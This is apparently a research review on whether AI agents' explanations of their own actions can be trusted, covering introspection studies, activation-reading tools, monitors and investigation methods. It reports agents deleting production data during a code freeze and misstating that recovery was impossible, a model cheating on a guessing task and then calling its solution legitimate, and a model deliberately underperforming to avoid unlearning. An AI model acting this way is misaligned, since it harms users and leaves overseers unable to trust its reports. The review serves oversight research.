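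If the J-lens listed nothing about a freeze before a deletion, the agent might have acted by habit, or it might have considered the freeze in a form the lens could not read. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misbehaviour could bypass the J-space, and they do not consider monitoring the J-space sufficient for safety. An empty list is therefore weak support for an agent's report that it "didn't think". If the list does contain a relevant word, and replacing that word changes the action, that is strong evidence against the report.

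### How outside researchers judged the evidence

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They had asked Anthropic's team to test whether information enters the J-space abruptly, as their theory predicts. The team gave Claude inputs that blended two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled on one country or the other.

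The two neuroscientists also proposed a test based on learning across a delay, which seems to require awareness in humans. Claude was given sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's predictions when the gap was long but not when there was no gap.

They write that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect that Claude is similar and cite the addition case, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient. If they are right, Claude's account of a step it held in its J-space would deserve more trust than its explanation of a habitual action. It would be particularly hard for Claude to know by introspection that it had acted without thinking, because it would have to recognise that deliberation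 was missing.

Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that Claude has a special set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these belong to a single system with shared rules about what enters it and what it affects. For instance, representations used in arithmetic might become available through a different mechanism from those used in creative writing. If so, researchers could not expect one readout to cover every kind of deliberation. Butlin and colleagues also say the J-space probably only approximates whatever workspace Claude has.

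Nanda is convinced that language models have an internal working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. The swaps in multi-step reasoning persuaded him most. He expects the J-lens to produce false positives and miss some things, and to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

Nanda repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They calculated the J-lens from 25 texts instead of a thousand. Swaps had a weak effect on what Qwen reported, and the experiments that involved telling the model to hold something in mind worked moderately well. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words succeeded, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

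For questions with an unstated step, swapping Qwen's answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Qwen might represent "France" and "Paris" with closely related patterns, so a successful swap of "France" would not necessarily show that Qwen reasoned from the country to its capital. The timing of the swaps counts against this explanation in Claude, but the replication does not rule it out in Qwen.

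Nanda's team also made a new finding in Qwen, which has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens lists when a sentence was ambiguous. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun. In one example where the team suppressed the patterns for these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The tokens seem to indicate an operation the model is carrying out, although suppressing them may also have disrupted the model in other ways. A similar pattern for weighing whether to act would be more informative about an agent's deletion than the word "delete", but the team looked for other tokens of this kind and found nothing as striking.

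## Models trained to report on themselves

The J-lens lets researchers look for deliberation without asking the model. Asking would be easier if the answers were reliable, and several teams have tried to train models to answer more reliably. Much of this work builds on *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour.

In a typical question, the researchers gave the model a prompt it might receive and asked, "What is the second character of your output?" The model had to answer without writing that output. The researchers also trained another model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, but the first model still predicted that behaviour more accurately.

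### What an advantage over outsiders would show

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. If two models learn from the same records and one predicts its own behaviour better than the other does, its advantage must come from something outside the records, most likely its own network.

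Even so, this kind of self-knowledge may be narrow. A model could work out internally what it would write and then pick out the second character, without knowing why it would write that. The failures in *Looking Inward* fit this explanation. The models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour on some questions about longer outputs, which a model probably cannot simulate in one forward pass. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. An agent explaining a deletion has to say what influenced it, which is closer to the tasks where these models had no advantage.

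Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which an accurate report of an internal state counts as introspection if the state helped to cause it. Song and colleagues, who ran their temperature experiments in reply, object with the example of a sleeping person whose temperature is taken by an experimenter. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues would call a process introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

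The thermometer example would also fail Lindsey's condition that the state must influence the report internally. Under the stricter definition, it also matters whether asking the model yields anything that asking another model would not. A report could depend on the right internal state and still be no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

### Evidence against a special advantage

A model might also predict itself well because the predictor and the target resemble each other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation on 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They chose grammar and word prediction because a researcher can calculate a model's internal preference in both. For two sentences S₁ and S₂, the preference is

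ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer:

ΔMeta = log P("1") − log P("2")

If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The researchers found no such advantage. How well one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended only on how similar the two models were. For grammar, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Both the answers and the probabilities judged the sentences fairly accurately, so the models had understood the question. They seem to have used different knowledge to answer it than they use to produce sentences.

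Song, Mahowald and Hu argue that *Looking Inward* did not control for this similarity. But they did not train their models to predict themselves, so their result does not rule out that training can create privileged access.

Later studies did use training, with mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how each model would behave if a prompt changed. Each learned to judge claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. The same paper notes that, on questions about hints, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access but Li and colleagues (2026) did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although it found a self-advantage on one task for one pair of models.

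An outside model can predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself can from the same information. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would show certain behaviours in evaluations. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their real behaviour when they saw only an abstract description, and 0.19 when they saw their own measured history. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same histories. The models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's, so the useful information was in the record.

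Privileged access therefore seems to depend on the task, and an explainer's capability can matter more than whether it is the model being explained. When an agent's explanation of its own actions is no better than an outsider's, a user has little reason to prefer it to the opinion of a stronger model that has read the log.

### Reporting hidden decision weights

Predicting an output does not require knowing what produced it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions in a particular way and asked the models to describe how they decided. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. One, named Macbeth, was always shopping for a condo.

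The options in each choice differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the rescaled value of an attribute. The models were trained on 50 choices by each character but were never given the weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense would not help a model infer the weights.

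This precaution answers an objection to earlier work. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in broad ways, such as taking risks or writing insecure code, and found that the models could describe this behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the models might have learned associations between insecure code and descriptions of it from their original training text. That text would not have linked Macbeth to a particular random weight for ceiling height.

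The researchers gave the models new choices and used their decisions to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These conversations did not include the models' decisions, so the models could not infer their weights from the transcript.

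The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether this training helped with new characters, for whom the models had to rely on the preferences they already had.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, compared with the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
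| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation found in people asked about their own decision weights is about 0.80, so the trained models came close to human accuracy on this kind of question.

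Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on choices might also have taught a model to state the matching weights without drawing on the process it uses to choose. The stated weights would then match the choices because the model learned both from the same data, and a later change to one ability might not affect the other. Researchers have to look inside the network to rule this out.

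### Accurate reports that nobody trained

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight Qwen3 models. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a much smaller set of weights whose output is added to the network's own. They trained it only on choices, not reports, using 100 characters such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine.

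Atkinson and colleagues measured two correlations. The first, decision performance, is between the weights a model uses and the weights its character should have. The second, faithfulness, is between the weights the model reports and those it uses, whether or not it has learned the right ones.

Models of every size became good at the decisions, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. It learned this much later than it learned the decisions. After 1,000 training steps, a tuned version scored 0.82 for decision performance and about 0.25 for faithfulness. After 3,000 steps, it scored 0.92 and 0.83.

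Before this training, all but the smallest model reported their preferences better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training then gave them arbitrary preferences that they could not infer from common sense. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters then had negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to be the opposite of their actual preferences. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

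The researchers suspected that where a model stores its preferences affects whether it can report them. When they switched off the adapter layer by layer, the faithful version of the large model lost its learned decisions 5 or 6 layers earlier in the network than the unfaithful one. Perhaps a model can state a preference only if it is stored before the layers that put preferences into words.

They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which could not report faithfully when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. When they froze the early layers and trained the later ones, faithfulness was about zero or negative, so the improvement did not come merely from training fewer weights. A model can thus use information to make decisions competently but be unable to use it when reporting on them, much as Claude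 adds numbers by a method it does not describe.

### Comparing the parts that decide with the parts that report

If a report draws on the same stored preference as the decision, the same parts of the network should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues looked for this overlap using attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an answer.

The researchers first froze the unfaithful and faithful versions of the large model. On top of each, they trained a very small adapter for one new character, using the same data for both. They kept only the 32 pairs that made good decisions and differed clearly in faithfulness. In each pair, the small adapter held what the model had learned about the new character.

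They then turned the adapter up in steps from nothing to full strength. At each step, they calculated how sensitive the model's predictions were to each number δ that the adapter adds to the activations:

a = average over steps of (δ × ∂L/∂δ)

L measures how far the predictions are from those the model makes with the adapter fully on. A strongly negative score a means that this part of the adapter does much to produce the final prediction. The researchers calculated one list of scores for choosing between two options and another for writing the numbers in a report. They compared the lists by the cosine of the angle between them:

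similarity = (a_decide · a_report) / (|a_decide| |a_report|)

A similarity of 1 means that the parts mattered in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 means that the two patterns were unrelated. The average was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. For reports, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 in both groups of models. For decisions, it mattered most at layer 38 in the faithful models and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

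These scores only approximate the effect of an intervention, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked the adapter's components by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. It took 8 to 12 times as many components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect in unfaithful models as in faithful ones.

The calculation does not use the meaning of the report, so it would work equally well if the model gave its weights in a code or language the researcher could not read. This could help researchers assess claims that nobody can check against behaviour, because a faithful report would share mechanisms with the process it describes. It also gives some evidence of grounding, which accuracy alone cannot provide.

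Researchers cannot yet use the measure to judge an individual report, because similarity varied widely among the faithful models, with a standard deviation of 0.26. A faithful model one standard deviation below its group's average would score 0.08, the same as the unfaithful group's average. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat low similarity as only weak evidence against a report. They also say that a faithful model with low similarity might be a correct confabulator, meaning that it gives the right answer through a process unconnected to its decisions.

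Some of the difference in overlap between the groups might reflect longer training rather than faithfulness, because every faithful model was built on the later version of the large model and every unfaithful one on the earlier version. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared 100 characters within the earlier version. Overlap was higher for the characters whose preferences that version reported more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.197, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

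The experiment is also much simpler than an accident like the deletion at PocketOS. Each character had five numerical preferences that combined by addition, and the researchers knew which small adapter contained them. No such adapter contains the reason for the deletion, so an investigator would have to decide which computation counted as the decision to delete before comparing it with the computation behind the confession.

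### Tools that translate activations into text

Researchers can have another model describe the activations instead of testing a model's own report. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool from two modified copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

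The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, E is an average over many activations, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for Claude models and other models in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. This does not mean that 60–80% of their statements are true, because the training doesn't reward truth itself. A false statement can improve the reconstruction if it leads the second copy to the right activation.

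Some descriptions contain errors that a reader can check against the text. When a text mentions a historical dynasty, the autoencoder's description may include a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Someone investigating an agent's deletion could give some weight to repeated descriptions of caution, but much less to a single sentence giving the agent's reason.

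Researchers can edit a description to test whether it is related to what the model does. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a starving rabbit, and the autoencoder's description at the end of the first line suggested that Claude already planned to use "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. At a high enough strength, Claude stopped ending its line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time.

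Further checks supported the autoencoder's explanation of why Opus 4.6 answered an English message about vodka in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the mention of vodka was not the whole cause. The researchers also found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in another language.

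An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a lightly retrained version of the model under study, which receives the activations and a question in its prompt. An investigator could ask an oracle whether the agent was considering the code freeze, whereas an autoencoder might describe something else. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that oracles need training examples with known answers, such as facts from the text that produced the activations. An oracle's answer about deliberation would therefore depend on how well it generalizes from other questions. Other supervised tools, which predict how a fine-tuned model will behave, have the same limitation.

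An autoencoder that scores better in training does not necessarily give an investigator better answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether autoencoders could reveal knowledge a model had not stated, detect that a hint had misled the model, and catch a fabrication it had not admitted. All measures improved early in training, but some of these abilities got worse as training continued. Letting the autoencoder use activations from several layers and tokens reduced the number of false claims and improved performance.

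Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that tools for turning activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to the update, the team still wants such monitors because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a log with no deliberation in it is increasingly weak evidence of whether the model deliberated.

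### Reports of whether deliberation took place

Binder and colleagues trained models to report properties of their outputs, and Plunkett and colleagues trained them to report their decision weights. Atkinson and colleagues tested models' reports of such weights without training the models to make them. The two studies led by Song tested reports about grammar, word prediction and temperature. None of these studies trained or tested a model's report of whether it had deliberated. The training on whether a reply was accidental or intended dealt with who had produced the reply, and counterfactual reflection training taught Claude which principles to apply.

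The questions about decision weights require five numbers as an answer, so a model that had chosen by habit, without weighing anything, could not report this. They also concern a decision the model does not write out, so the answer describes a general tendency more than a particular event. A coding agent with this training might correctly report that it gives little weight to code freezes, but Jason Lemkin would still not know whether it had considered his freeze before it ran the command.

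Training a model to report whether it deliberated before acting would require many examples with known answers. Plunkett and colleagues could infer a model's decision weights from its choices, but an agent can issue the same delete command whether or not it deliberated. The answers would have to come from experiments on the model's activations, such as swapping concepts in the J-space. If those experiments missed some of the deliberation, the training would teach the model to deny it.

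## How to test a claim of acting without thinking

Unless a model has been trained to report on its deliberation, readers have to test its claim that it "acted without thinking." The main cases so far show what such a test has to handle.

| Case | What the model reported | What people could establish without it | Did the report follow the internal state? | What misled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
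| Replit agent | It "panicked instead of thinking" | It deleted the data, and a rollback recovered it | Unknown | General knowledge of databases, when it ruled out recovery |
| PocketOS agent | It "guessed instead of verifying" | It deleted a live volume, and the published sequence contains no check | Unknown | An interface without an undo function, when it called the loss permanent |
| Shopping agent | It had no reason to buy 72 eggs | The eggs were in the cart | Unknown, but the answer changed when the user objected | Possibly the user's objection |
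| Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding | It carried the 1 | The network combined an estimate with a last digit | No | School explanations in its training text |
| Claude Opus 4.1, planted concept | It noticed a thought and named it | The researcher planted the concept | Yes, in about 20% of trials at the best setting | Random patterns, which it took for real words |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prefilled word | The word was an accident | The researcher wrote the word | Yes, in part | A matching concept planted beforehand |
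| Llama 3.1 70B, prefilled opening | Someone else began its reply | The researchers knew who began it | Yes, but not the surprise signal | Altered results stored at the user's message |
| Qwen3 14B, harmful prefill | It had not meant the reply | The researchers wrote the opening | Mostly it followed the harm in the text | Harmless prefills, which it claimed |
| Qwen3 32B, trained preferences | How much each attribute mattered | The researchers estimated this from its choices | Yes, but only after long training | Possibly preferences stored too late in the network |

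The fourth column is filled in only where researchers measured or changed something inside the model, or inferred it from many of the model's choices. After an accident, behavioural tests should come first, because they don't require access to activations and they show which internal state is worth looking for.

Before asking the agent anything, the investigator should save the whole context: the instructions, tool results, reasoning, model version and temperature, and the token probabilities if the provider supplies them. The first test is to read the log for written reasoning about the action.

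### Running the same moment again

An investigator can restore the context as it stood just before the command and let the model continue 100 times. The tools must be simulated so that they record a delete command without carrying it out. If the model deletes the volume in 2 of the 100 runs, chance played a large part in the accident. If it does so in 95, it had a strong tendency to delete in that situation. These estimates are rough, since the true rate could plausibly be 0.6% to 7% in the first case and 89% to 98% in the second.

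The rate at which a model takes an action across repeated runs most directly measures how surprising the action is. An action with a probability of 2% has a surprisal of 5.6 bits, and one with a probability of 95% has a surprisal of 0.07 bits. The rate gives little evidence about deliberation, because a model that makes the same deletion in 95 of 100 runs could be acting out of habit or reasoning its way to the same mistake each time.

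The result also depends on where the reruns start. In *Why Did My Model Do That?* (March 2026), Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2 Thinking 15 queries to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. A program told it whether each guess was too high or too low, but was right only 70% of the time. The program's code revealed which file held the number, and the model cheated by reading that file in 76.8% of runs.

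After each paragraph of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured how likely it was to continue with "But maybe we can cheat". By this measure, the runs split into two groups within the first ten paragraphs. About 80% of runs in one group ended in cheating, compared with few in the other. Yet when the model considered cheating in its first stretch of reasoning, it typically did so 88% of the way through. Restarting from two different opening paragraphs led to cheating in 65.3% and 37.7% of runs. An investigator who reran an agent only from the last sentence before a deletion could therefore find a deletion rate near 100% and miss the earlier point at which the outcome was still open.

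### Changing one fact at a time

If an agent weighed whether to act, changing a fact that counts for or against the action should change how often it acts. An investigator could remove the code freeze, label the volume "production" or add the provider's documentation, then rerun the agent on each edited context.

*Would this change your answer?* describes an automated version of this method. In 26 of 30 runs, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. After the investigating model renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 runs. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. According to the paper, a complete investigation costs $1 to $2.

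Such experiments can show that an agent's motive may not be the obvious one. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test and a document saying that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored above 50%. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, which looks like self-preservation, but its written reasoning showed confusion about what the user wanted. When the researchers clarified that the user was not asking for a low score, but left the threat in place, the rate fell to 4.2%.

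The researchers also compared a model's stated reasons with the effects of changing the facts. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in 65% of runs. When the client monitored vehicles instead of people, the rate fell to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change. Yet when the model had to justify its edits, it cited legal compliance and protecting investors in at least 96% of cases and ethical concerns in only 84%.

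When the researchers instead asked Kimi to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which matched the experiment. But it gave the same ranking when it read the record as an outsider, so it did not need introspection to answer correctly. The ranking also didn't show that Kimi's concern depended heavily on who would read the message. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board but in only 11% of emails to landlords.

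Testing a claim by changing one fact is difficult. In the arithmetic test, R1 still failed deliberately 34.9% of the time after a sentence was added asking for its "maximum mathematical capabilities", because it found reasons not to follow the sentence. Presenting the secret-number task as a casual game reduced cheating from 76.8% to 56.5%, but it also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Moving the company in the email task from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several stronger reasons for disclosure, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%.

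An unchanged deletion rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignored a freeze. A changed rate doesn't prove that the agent weighed the freeze, because a model could have learned to stop whenever it sees the word "freeze". A stricter test would use two facts that matter only together. Researchers could write in one file that volume 7 serves the booking system, and in another that customers are using the booking system today. If the deletion rate falls only when both facts are present, the model has probably connected them, in writing or silently.

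### Asking the agent in several ways

An investigator should ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next. One question could be neutral, such as "What led to this command?" Two others could make opposite assumptions, such as "Why did you decide to override the freeze?" and "Why did you run this without considering the freeze?" An agent that accepts both assumptions is responding to the wording. For yes-or-no questions, the investigator could follow Wang and colleagues, who told Claude that its earlier text "may or may not" have been altered and gave it a fixed answer to use for each possibility.

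The investigator also needs to know how the model usually answers. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), researchers showed models code and asked whether they had written it. GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 cases, while Grok and Gemini said yes to between 58% and 97% of the code, depending on the test. Most models answered much the same way for their own code as for other models' code. A "no" from GPT-5 was therefore no evidence about who had written the code.

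The same problem affects questions about causes. The paper *Would this change your answer?* asked two Qwen models whether removing a hint would have changed their answer. Before any special training, the 8-billion-parameter model almost always said yes and the 397-billion-parameter model almost always said no, whatever the truth. A tester could detect such habits by asking the same question after harmless runs, or after runs in which the agent asked for permission.

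Asking in a new conversation shows how the model judges the log when it isn't defending its own conduct. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated at the number game, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked it in the same conversation whether its solution was legitimate, and it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When it read the log in a new conversation, it never said yes, so its answers were less accurate in the conversation where it had produced the solution. An answer that changes between conversations need not come from private knowledge of the earlier computation.

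### Comparing the agent with an outsider

An investigator can ask another model to explain the agent's action from the same log, then change the facts and test whether the agent's explanation or the other model's better predicts what the agent does.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

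gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%. The models' explanations achieved gains of 11% to 37%. The researchers then substituted explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. Some of that advantage may come from reasoning that the other models did not have access to, but the Gemma models, which do not write such reasoning, also showed an advantage.

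This conflicts with the finding in *Would this change your answer?* that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The tasks differed, and a small advantage averaged over thousands of cases is weak evidence about one agent's explanation. Some explanations were also misleading. In one dilemma, four men would die if GPT-5.2 did nothing, and four women would die if it swerved. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, every model that used the explanation to make a prediction got it wrong.

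An investigator could also ask the agent itself to predict what change would have stopped it from running the command, then make that change and rerun the context. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tried this with seven models. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then proposed a change that would reverse its judgement. The researchers tested the proposal in a new conversation.

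The proposed changes reversed the judgement 97% of the time, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, only 36% of the changes reversed it. Across three such tasks, the models found the smallest change 2.9% of the time when not asked for it and 14.9% when asked. In a blog post of the same name, Mayne writes that the models did not try to work out how they would behave, and that prompting them to do so hardly helped.

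These models were from 2025 or earlier. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their own decisions. It also found that one way of prompting for reasons made the edits look more convincing but change the decision less often. If an agent says it would have stopped had there been ten warnings, a lock and a human supervisor, it is probably right, but an investigator can't tell from this which of them mattered. The claim "I would have asked if the volume had been labelled production" is worth testing, because an investigator can change that one fact.

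### Testing the computation behind the command

A model's developer, or anyone running an open-weight model, can recompute its activations from the saved text. The J-lens, applied to these activations, might list "freeze" or "production" just before the command, but a listed word may not have influenced the command.

*Would this change your answer?* found that tools for reading Gemma's activations did not improve Claude Opus 4.8's judgements of whether a change to a prompt would alter Gemma's behaviour. Claude ranked true claims above false ones 81.4% of the time from the transcript alone, and 80.8% to 81.2% of the time with a tool, depending on which of the three it used. One of the tools, a natural-language autoencoder, stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the change did alter the behaviour.

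In one example, a user asked Gemma, acting as an agent, about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma made a tool call requesting the goals of a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied this default value from the description of a different tool, which the researchers confirmed by changing the value. Opus had leaned towards this explanation before it read the autoencoder's descriptions, but they mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity.

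Changing activations is more informative than only reading them, which is all the experiment allowed the tools to do. Suppose the J-lens lists "staging" before the deletion. The investigator replaces that pattern with the one for "production" and reruns the moment another 100 times. If deletions fall from 90 to 10, the model's representation of the volume's purpose helped cause the command. Replacing the "staging" pattern with an unrelated one of the same size should have little effect. If no replacement changes the deletion rate, the method may have missed the relevant computation, so the investigator has to check that it works on a run in which the model clearly did consider the volume's purpose.

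Testing whether the confession was introspective requires one more experiment. The investigator alters the activations just before the command, leaving the visible text unchanged, then removes the alteration and asks why the agent acted. Lindsey used this design with the word "bread", and *From Simulation to Enaction* used a version of it with stored keys and values. If removing the consideration of risk makes the agent more likely to say that it did not consider the risk, its report depends on the earlier state. If the answers stay the same, the agent is probably working from the transcript. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence when the alteration is small or when the agent might recompute its earlier thought from the unaltered text.

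Training can provide a related test. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their behaviour, using answers that described how they had behaved before the training. The training also changed their behaviour, and their explanations matched the new behaviour better than the old. Nobody had told the models about the change, which suggests a link between their behaviour and their explanations. Measuring whether the same parts of the network contribute to the command and the confession could give further evidence of this link.

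The next table shows how the tests apply to an agent that says it wrote out no reasoning, did not deliberate silently, and was surprised by its own action.

| Test | No written reasoning | No silent deliberation | Surprised by its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full log | For: no reasoning about whether to act. Against: any such reasoning | Does not decide | Does not decide |
| Rerun 100 times | Does not decide | Does not decide | For: about 2 deletions. Against: about 95 |
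| Change one fact | Does not decide | Weakly for: the rate never changes. Against: the rate follows facts that the model had to combine, with no written reasoning | Does not decide |
| Ask with opposite assumptions | The log overrides the answer | Weakly for: it always denies deliberating. Weakly against: it always describes deliberating | Weakly for: it always reports surprise. Weakly against: it always denies it |
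| Ask another model, or a fresh session | For: the reader finds no reasoning in the full log. Against: the reader finds some | Weakly for: the agent denies deliberating, and its account predicts changed runs better than the reader's. Weakly against: it describes deliberating, and its account does better | Weakly for: the agent reports surprise and separates rare actions from common ones better than the reader. Weakly against: it denies surprise and separates them better |
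| Read the activations | Does not decide | Weakly for: no relevant concept appears. Weakly against: one does | For: the recomputed probability is low. Against: it is high |
| Remove or swap a concept | Does not decide | For: no swap changes the rate, though the method works elsewhere. Against: swapping the assessment of risk changes it | Does not decide |
| Alter the earlier state, then ask | The log overrides the answer | For an introspective report: the answer follows the state. Against: it stays the same | For an introspective report: the answer follows the probability. Against: it stays the same |

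The last row is about where the report comes from, not whether it is true. The entries on reruns and probabilities use "surprise" in its technical sense.

### How far one statement should move an investigator

Even a fairly informative answer may not settle much. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, Qwen3 14B disowned 87.3% of the replies that researchers had begun for it and 13.2% of its own, a likelihood ratio of 6.6.

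Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that a reply was prefilled. Out of 10,000 such replies, 100 would be prefilled, and the model would disown about 87 of them. It would also disown about 1,307 of the 9,900 it wrote itself. A disowned reply would therefore have about a 6% chance of having been prefilled. The disowning multiplies the odds of prefilling by 6.6, but raising the probability from 1% to 50% would require multiplying them by 99.

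Even the 6.6 ratio applies only to requests where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe. Other comparisons in the same study give lower ratios.

| Comparison | Prefilled replies disowned | Own replies disowned | Ratio | A 1% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill changed whether the reply was safe | 87.3% | 13.2% | 6.6 | 6.3% |
| All requests | 57.9% | 16.1% | 3.6 | 3.5% |
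| Prefill made no such difference | 36.6% | 18.3% | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| Harmless prefill, all requests | 15.9% | 16.1% | 1.0 | 1.0% |

These ratios don't apply to actions an agent takes on its own. The study compared text that someone else had begun with text that the model had written alone, but an agent that deletes a database normally writes the whole command itself. A test would have to show whether the agent deliberated before acting, and nobody has measured how often agents say "I acted without thinking" after deliberating and how often they say it after not deliberating. People also usually ask the agent about its action after visible damage, and the damage itself may prompt the claim, since Qwen3 14B disowned replies mainly because they were harmful.

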